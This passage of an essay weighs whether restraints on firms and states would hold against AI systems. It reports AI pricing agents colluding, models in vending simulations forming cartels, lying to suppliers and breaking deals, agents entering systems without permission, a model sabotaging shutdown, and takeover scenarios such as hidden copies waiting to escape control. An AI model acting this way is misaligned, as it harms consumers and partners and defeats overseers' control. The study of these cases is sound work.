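Profit margins rose after adoption, but in a 2021 draft Assad and colleagues found the increase only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had merely helped stations to judge what drivers would pay, isolated stations should have gained too. In areas with exactly two stations, according to the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, margins did not change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. (The margin is a small part of the pump price, so drivers saw a much smaller increase.)

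Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, conclude only that adopting the software "may have softened competition". They could not look inside it to see whether it had learned to punish price cuts or had matched them so quickly that cutting prices no longer won customers.

### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no special training to set prices, so any shopkeeper can use one for this. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market with two sellers. In each round the model received its costs, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. It received no description of how demand worked and no indication that its competitor was a program, and it could communicate only through its prices.

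Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority. The first also warned against anything that would undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price with the second version was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The first version led to clearly higher prices, and the sellers' combined profits came close to a monopolist's.

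The models' notes help explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. They also told the model to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion because an impatient seller cares less about retaliation, but the average price hardly changed.

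Better models still set prices above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, so the sellers captured about 43% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. A follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

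The results extend beyond posted prices. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 bid in auctions, instructions that stressed low payments led both bidders to bid well below what the item was worth to them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the goods among themselves.

Competition between firms might weed out the most collusive instructions. When a model given the first version competed with one given the second, the model with the second version charged less and earned more, although both charged more than the competitive price. The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one, with two permanent sellers and no newcomers to undercut them. Since the instructions never mention antitrust law, the experiments can't show whether the threat of a penalty would change the models' behaviour.

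### Simulated vending machines

Unlike the models in these pricing experiments, models can make deals and lie in Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the original as a test of whether models stay coherent over long periods while ordering stock and setting prices for one simulated vending machine. According to *AutoVend* (2026), the second edition lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several models compete, each running its own machine. Each model starts with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance.

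Anthropic's models have behaved very differently on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude and wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, ended with just over $8,000 on average. It pressed a supplier for discounts by citing lower quotes it had made up, and it organized a price cartel in the Arena, according to Inc.

Its successor Opus 4.8 also stayed out of cartels, but apparently for a different reason than Sonnet 4.5. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning that collusion was "risky and probably against the rules", and concludes that the model seemed to fear bad consequences more than it objected on ethical grounds. If so, this is deterrence in Becker's sense, and such a model might collude once it judged that nobody was watching.

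The next model tested, Claude Fable 5, went back to the earlier tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model was the only one of three in the Arena to propose fixing prices, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This resembles how US Steel stayed dominant by controlling supplies.

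In July 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compete in a vending simulation covering one year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take customers from both competitors, and human cartels often collapse because of the same kind of undercutting.

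Opus 5 finished first in a vending machine simulation, with an average balance of $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers. An owner who chose the most profitable model would therefore have favoured power-seeking, at least in a market without an antitrust authority or a fraud court.

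It is hard to say how far this carries over to real businesses. Some models detected that they were in a simulation, which may lead a model to bluff as people do in a board game. The instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages ruthlessness. The pricing experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are stronger evidence because prices rose without any such encouragement.

### Agreement, attribution and intent

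Suppose two shops each let a language model set prices, and both shops' prices rise to the monopoly level. To punish the shops as a cartel under American law, a prosecutor first has to prove an agreement. A shop may lawfully watch a competitor's price and match it, as long as it decides to do so on its own. The models in the pricing experiments only watched and matched prices in this way. Their customers paid cartel prices, but a prosecutor would have no meeting or message to show a court.

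If the models exchange e-mails about a minimum price, as they did in Vending-Bench, the e-mails at least look like an agreement. The prosecutor then has to show that the shops are responsible for it. A company is normally responsible for deals its employees make as part of their job, but software is not an employee or a legal person. A court would probably treat the e-mails as the company's own if the company had let the software negotiate for it, but courts have rarely ruled on this.

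A criminal case also requires proof that somebody knowingly took part. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who doesn't want to collude and asks the model beforehand whether it would. GPT-4 firmly said no. Several merchants who relied on that answer could then charge collusive prices in good faith. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust prosecutor, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," a sign that the Justice Department won't accept ignorance as an excuse.

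Fraud law has the same difficulty with intent, because it usually requires someone who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. When a model invents a cheaper quote to get a discount, its owner may know nothing about it. An owner who discovers the lies and keeps the money is much easier to prosecute. This gives companies a reason not to read their agents' e-mails, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

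Some laws do not require proof of intent. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Courts could also hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* argues that the law cannot punish software, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that designed it, supplied it or authorized its use. But to apply product liability, a court would first have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, and what counts as a defect in a system designed to act on its own.

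Which company pays also matters, because each can prevent only some offences. A shopkeeper can hardly know that one harmless-looking sentence in the instructions will raise prices, but the model's developer can test for this and change the model for every shop at once. But the developer can't monitor every shop, and only the shopkeeper decides whether to give the agent access to competitors' e-mail addresses.

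### RealPage

The best-known American case about pricing software avoided most of these problems because people had chosen to share information. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. A 2022 ProPublica investigation drew attention to it, and the Justice Department sued in 2024. The government claimed that landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, which the software used to align their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolization, as Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains.

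RealPage settled in November 2025. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, to end the surveys that collected that data, and to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor will check its compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, though it can end after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

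RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, but CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* notes that suits by states and tenants continued. RealPage told RISMedia (2025) that it had already made or planned the changes the settlement required. If so, the settlement required little more of it than accepting monitoring. Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that a judge approved the deal in May 2026. The landlord Greystar had settled by then, and Mealey's' *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports a final judgment against another landlord in July. RealPage therefore counts as "penalized but left in place" in 2026, near the mild end of that category.

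The settlement also meant that the court didn't have to decide whether landlords who follow the same software have agreed with one another. It mainly restricts private data, so it does little to prevent the kind of collusion that Fish and colleagues found. Their models had only their own results and their competitors' prices, and anyone can look up those prices in most real markets.

### Official responses to the 2026 incidents

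In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission, mostly during tests. The FTC opened an industry-wide investigation, which became public on 30 September. It is examining whether the companies broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Failing to contain an agent adequately could count as unfair, and exaggerating safeguards could count as deceptive.

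On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported in early November that the agency had announced no formal action against either company. Anthropic had warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change the design of its models.

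FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that the agents are offenders in their own right. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, he said in September, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said the logs showed the systems following instructions. OpenAI describes these events as misalignment, meaning actions the users did not intend. The disagreement affects who is liable and why. If an agent did what it was told, ordinary rules about people who misuse tools are enough. If it did something nobody wanted, the government has to show that the developer was careless or persuade a court to apply strict liability.

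Australia held a parliamentary hearing after an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and called the company's response "not good enough".

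Kwon also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Detecting such incidents therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly developers search their own records and whether they report what they find. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search and had notified over 100 organizations worldwide. Penalizing every reported incident would give companies a reason to search less, unless the penalty for concealment was much larger.

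The parliamentary committee's first recommendations address this problem. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wants independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report incidents. The committee also wants security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting.

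In October the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had violated Australian law. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that by 1 December the government had set up a task force and a rapid review, and that the incident had strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. In both countries, the developers have so far faced legal demands, public criticism and the cost of reviewing their records. Neither government has announced a fine, or any measure against an AI system itself.

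## Whether the record of firms and states carries over to AI systems

Governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026 with existing laws written for people and companies. Whether such laws can restrain more capable AI systems depends on how closely those systems resemble the organizations that courts, competitors and rival states have restrained before. Both sides of the AI risk debate use this comparison and disagree mainly about which differences matter.

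### An argument that may prove too much

In 2022 Katja Grace used corporations to test the usual argument for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. Her essay for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, divides the argument into three steps. First, people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals and are more capable than any human. Second, most of those goals will be very bad for humanity, because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals people want, and because more control over the world helps with almost any goal. Third, systems with such goals will take over the future, either quickly, with a decisive new technology, or slowly, by gathering wealth and power.

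Grace then repeats the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their employees can together do far more than any individual. A corporation's goals match society's imperfectly, and one that cared only about revenue might be useful for a while and then do serious harm once it had enough influence. Corporations also seek power. By the same reasoning, they should be about to take control of the future from everyone else. They do cause problems, but hardly anybody thinks they will end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

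If she is right, the argument about AI lacks a premise, but her comparison doesn't show which one. She suggests, for example, that corporations may be safe because they consist of people who can rein them in, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. She accepts that critics may point to such a difference, provided their argument about AI then relies on it. She concludes that AI risk is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

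Humanity's survival alone is weak evidence that corporations are safe. If they had carried a 2% risk of destroying humanity every year, the chance of surviving 150 years would still have been about 5%, and nobody would be left to record the other outcome. Stronger evidence is that no corporation has come close to destroying humanity, and that even Standard Oil split itself up when a court ordered it to.

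### What corporations lack

Some critics answer Grace's challenge by naming the missing premise. They argue that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it employs only a small share of the world's people, and its employees are hard to coordinate because they only partly share its aims. AI developers, however, will keep building more capable systems as long as people have harder problems to solve. These critics therefore expect AI to become more powerful than any corporation could.

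Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, compares companies with such AI in more detail on Arbital. A company far outperforms any individual at work it can divide among many people, such as designing an airliner. It has a much smaller advantage when one person has to do all the thinking. In 2010, for example, the best Go player at a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that an outsider can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. A company also can't think faster than its employees or redesign their brains.

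A company is constrained partly by its employees, who have their own interests. Employees who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive, for example, would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to others. An AI system might avoid this weakness by adding copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It could also run much faster than people and improve its own workings. Yudkowsky therefore calls it a fallacy to infer from the dangers of corporations that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous.

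Grace doubts that such advantages are worth as much as they seem. In her view, people owe most of their power to knowledge and institutions that others built, so a genius in the Stone Age would have struggled to fetch water. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. A somewhat superhuman AI would probably sell its work to the rest of the economy, as people do, and its owners would keep the money. But she also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, two of the corporation's main weaknesses.

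Others prefer to compare AI with governments, which have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them. An account of the dangers of large organizations would be badly misleading if it described only companies and left out the conquerors whom no coalition stopped. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

### Hanson's case for law and competition

Robin Hanson argues in Quillette that the restraints on firms will also work on AI. He says that large organizations supply most AI, and that they monitor and test it because they suffer when it causes damage or embarrassment. Customers can also switch to a competitor with similar abilities. If a failure could hurt outsiders more than the supplier, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

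Hanson does not expect AI systems to be kind. He argues that economists attribute most obedience to fear of punishment and disapproval, which doesn't require the offender to share anyone's morals. He adds that a group considering seizing everyone else's property would have to worry about the precedent, because its members could be the next victims. Hanson compares the worst failures to military coups and to managers who steal from shareholders, and says these usually don't threaten the rest of the world. But coups sometimes do harm outsiders. The Japanese cabinet's failure to control its officers led to the occupation of Manchuria, which had 30 million inhabitants.

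An AI much cleverer than its owner might use its position for its own ends. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson replied that research on principals and agents does not find that cleverer agents make the problem worse. That research covers human agents, so it is weak evidence about agents far cleverer than any human. The unauthorized conquests somewhat support his view, because the officers' advantage was better information rather than greater intelligence. But an AI doing work that its owner can't follow would have the same advantage, as Hanson acknowledges in Quillette.

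The main reply is that he assumes the law can still be enforced against AI systems. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* accepts that if a household robot stabs someone, people can sue its maker and buy another brand. They can't do either if the product has dismantled the courts and the army. This is the same gap as in Becker's formula, because the offender can change its own chance of punishment.

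Hanson considers such a takeover unlikely because progress rarely comes in a few big jumps (he calls such progress "lumpy"). In the 2019 interview he cited the gradual improvement of locomotives and the small share of scientific citations that goes to the most famous papers. If AI also improves in many small steps, no developer should get far ahead of the others.

But smooth progress can produce a large lead if it is fast. Suppose two developers' systems improve at the same steady rate, but one is two months behind. If output doubles every four months, the leader's system produces about 1.4 times as much as its rival's. If output doubles every week, it produces about 400 times as much. AISafety.info adds that even gradual progress could reach a point where many AI systems find they can take power together. Hanson's evidence about lumpiness doesn't address either possibility.

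### Identifying the offender

Firms and states were easier to restrain when enforcers could identify the offender, and when the offender had something to lose and depended on people who could refuse to cooperate or inform on it. Enforcers also had to act before the offender's gains became irreversible, and they needed the backing of a coalition stronger than the offender.

Firms and states were seldom hard to identify. Cartels hid their agreements, but once investigators uncovered a cartel, they could name its members. Even when Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea, other governments soon knew they were Russian.

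AI agents are much harder to tell apart than firms or states. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap models no longer exist, and the other systems say they followed instructions.

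Such a case raises two questions. The first is which person or company an AI acted for, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. The second is which AI systems share a goal and so behave as one agent, which they call "thick" identity. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's offences and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna never deters Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will even confess to help Betty, and only punishing both will deter them.

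It is hard to know which AI systems will act together and which will compete. Copies of a model may share a goal or compete, and models from different companies may work together. An agent's parts can change one by one until none of the original is left, and many agents exist only for minutes. Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Resistance increased when models were warned that no other copy existed, which suggests that some models treat their copies as a continuation of themselves. The warning may instead have just made the shutdown seem more important.

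They propose a corporation owned by humans and run by AI systems, which they call an "A-corp". An AI manager would hold a secure digital key to the company and could issue limited permissions. One copy might be allowed to spend up to $100, while another could only view network settings. A bank would check the permission before making a payment, and investigators could trace the records back to the owner. The law would treat everything done with a valid permission as the company's act, so nobody would have to settle how many agents were involved.

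This would make ordinary commerce much easier to police, but it would add little protection against an AI that operates on stolen computers without registering. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would not be enough, and suggest enforcing the rules where AI systems need access to computing power or the American market. The AI systems' companies would also normally have limited liability, so anyone who won a lawsuit against one with little capital could collect little. Courts can make owners pay the debts of companies with too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues would consider ending limited liability if that proved inadequate.

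### Something to lose

Firms could lose assets and customers, and their managers could go to prison. States could lose trade, credit or territory. When the threat of punishment failed to deter them, it was usually because the punishment was unlikely or too small, as it was for many cartels.

AI systems today own nothing, so a court can't fine them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes conflict more likely. They use game theory to show that humans and advanced AI systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

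In an invented example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits so that they can trade. They point out in Lawfare that corporations and states already have such rights. If trade raises the value of peace for each side from 3 to 5, and attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 4, each side prefers peace when it expects the other to keep it. It should still attack if it expects to be attacked. But if an AI became strong enough to gain 10 by attacking, trade would no longer restrain it. These rights therefore help most while the two sides are roughly equal in strength.

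How much an AI owns also affects how well courts can deter it. Hanson expects wages for AI work to fall close to the cost of running the systems, because anyone can make more copies. An AI that earned so little would have few savings to lose, but a court could still take away the computing power it needs. That is a stronger threat than a fine is to most companies, as long as the AI can't get computing power elsewhere.

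Deterrence also requires that the penalty fall on the whole agent. If a thousand copies share a goal, deleting one may harm the agent no more than one employee's resignation harms a company.

### People who can refuse or inform

Large organizations need many people, any of whom may talk. In one sample of large American frauds, employees exposed more cases than the securities regulator did. States also depended on cooperation, and a coup can collapse when soldiers refuse to join it. But soldiers sometimes helped people who were defying the government. The Italian troops who were supposed to stop D'Annunzio joined him, and a staff officer in Tokyo warned the Manchurian plotters.

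For now, AI systems depend heavily on people, who run the power stations and data centres and can deny AI systems access to money or machinery. Grace thinks this could hold back even a clever AI if people distrusted it and denied it jobs and legal rights. But developers sell these systems largely because they replace human workers, so each successful sale leaves fewer people who could refuse.

Copies of one AI are also poor informers. Suppose each of 50 employees who know about a crime has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%, and with 200 employees it is 98%. If 200 identical copies all reach the same decision, the chance stays at 2%. Different models may behave more independently. In simulated markets, some have undercut partners they had just fixed prices with.

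Identical copies of an AI system make enforcement easier in one way, because a developer can learn about all of them by testing one, which a company can't do with its employees. The test is useful only if the copy acts the same way when it suspects it is being watched as when it doesn't, and some models have recognized that they were in a simulation.

Insiders might report wrongdoing less often in A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to share power only with systems that have the same goals, and to audit their subordinates regularly. That would give courts a coherent agent to deter, but it would also remove much of the internal disagreement that has exposed fraud and slowed human corporations.

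### Acting before the gain is irreversible

The length of a delay in restraining an offender mattered less than what the offender could make irreversible in the meantime. Courts often took decades to restrain a monopolist, but they could usually still do so when they ruled. Kuwait regained its independence seven months after Iraq invaded, but the states that Qin conquered were never permanently restored.

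AI could shorten the time available to respond. If a system did a month of human work every hour, a regulator that took a week to act would give it time to do 14 years' worth. But much of what leads to power is harder to speed up. Someone still has to build factories, test medicines on patients and win over customers, and Grace expects rapid progress mainly in work where thinking takes most of the time. Better monitoring would help, much as the telegraph was associated with fewer unauthorized conquests, but only if the people warned were ready to act.

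An AI might also wait, like the system in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. Human conspirators wait too, but they risk betrayal, illness and old age in the meantime. A system that could make hidden copies of itself would also be hard to remove, since enforcers would have to find every copy. Arbel and colleagues question whether a copied model would always count as the same agent, but the copies could be dangerous even if they were separate agents.

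Lawsuits come too late for catastrophic harm. Noema argues that ordinary damages after a near miss are inadequate because nobody can hold a developer liable for an uninsurable catastrophe. Suppose a type of failure causes $10 million of damage in 99 cases out of 100 and a $1 trillion catastrophe in the other. The average harm is about $10 billion. A developer with assets of $100 billion can pay no more than that after the catastrophe, so its average liability is about $1 billion, a tenth of the harm. If the catastrophe also destroys the courts, the developer's average liability falls to about $10 million.

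Damages after near misses could be set much higher, but a legislature would have to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that had never happened. A Lawfare article on tort law gives lawsuits an important but subsidiary role in governing advanced AI. That seems right, because lawsuits begin only after something has gone wrong, and a first serious offence that society may not recover from has to be prevented.

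### A stronger coalition

Firms nearly always had a stronger government above them, while states had to rely on coalitions that often formed late or not at all.

People and their governments now control far more weapons, money and computing power than any AI system does. They may keep that advantage as AI improves, since they can use some AI systems to watch others. A modern soldier could defeat a crowd of medieval ones, but no soldier can take over a modern country alone, because everybody else has better weapons too. Similarly, an AI that could easily overpower the world of 2022 might not be able to overpower the world that exists when somebody builds it.

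This hope depends on whether the AI systems would side with people. Copies of one model have a lot in common, and even different models might gain more by cooperating with one another. But coordinating in secret is difficult, and conspirators who plan to break all their other promises have little reason to trust one another. Conflict among the AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, though. Qin's rivals had good reasons to distrust one another, and their distrust helped Qin defeat them all.

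### AI near human ability and AI that outmatches its enforcers

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two situations. In one, many AI systems of around human ability work alongside each other, people and firms in the same economy. In the other, a single AI system, or several acting together, can defeat anyone who tries to restrain them.

| Condition | Many AI systems near human ability | AI that outmatches its enforcers |
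|---|---|---|
| Offender can be identified | Often, if developers keep good records and agents act for registered owners | Unlikely if it wants to hide |
| It has something to lose | Yes, if it or its owner holds assets | Little, once it can take what it needs |
| It depends on people | Heavily, though less as machines take over their work | Perhaps not at all |
| Enforcers can act in time | Usually, since its plans need money and physical work | Perhaps never |
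| A stronger coalition exists | Yes | No, unless other AI systems help |
| Closest historical cases | Cartels, accounting fraud, officers who acted without orders | Qin after it held half the land, European conquests overseas |

The record of firms is most informative about the first situation, and it is only moderately reassuring. Authorities missed most cartels, and regulators sometimes protected the offender. If AI systems behave like firms, we should expect many undetected offences and some very profitable ones, with enough time to correct the worst of them. Grace adds that people may prefer to give important jobs to a person using less autonomous software, because they can't verify what an AI wants. This would also restrain AI systems before they commit any offence.

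Only a few historical cases bear on the second situation, and in those the weaker side usually lost. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, though they also found local allies. These cases may even be too optimistic as a guide to AI, because an AI with enough robots would not need anyone's labour. Qin taxed and conscripted the people it conquered, and Britain taxed Bengal, so both had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive.

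People could also lose control gradually without any AI breaking the law. They might legally own the whole economy but find it harder each year to get what they want, because the AI systems running it pursue targets that only roughly match their wishes. The directors of the East India Company faced a similar problem when their agents conquered territory against their instructions. But people already deal with large companies that have far more information than they do, and most people are still better off than their ancestors were. It is unclear whether that would remain true if AI systems made nearly all the decisions.

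The two situations have to be weighed separately in any forecast. Let w be the chance that AI stays in the first situation, a the chance that constraints hold there, and b the chance that they hold in the second. The overall chance that they hold is

w × a + (1 − w) × b.

Suppose w is 50%, a is 90% and b is 20%, which makes the total 55%. If new evidence from antitrust or fraud cases raised a to 100%, the total would rise only to 60%. Halving the chance of the second situation instead, so that w was 75%, would raise the total to 72.5%.
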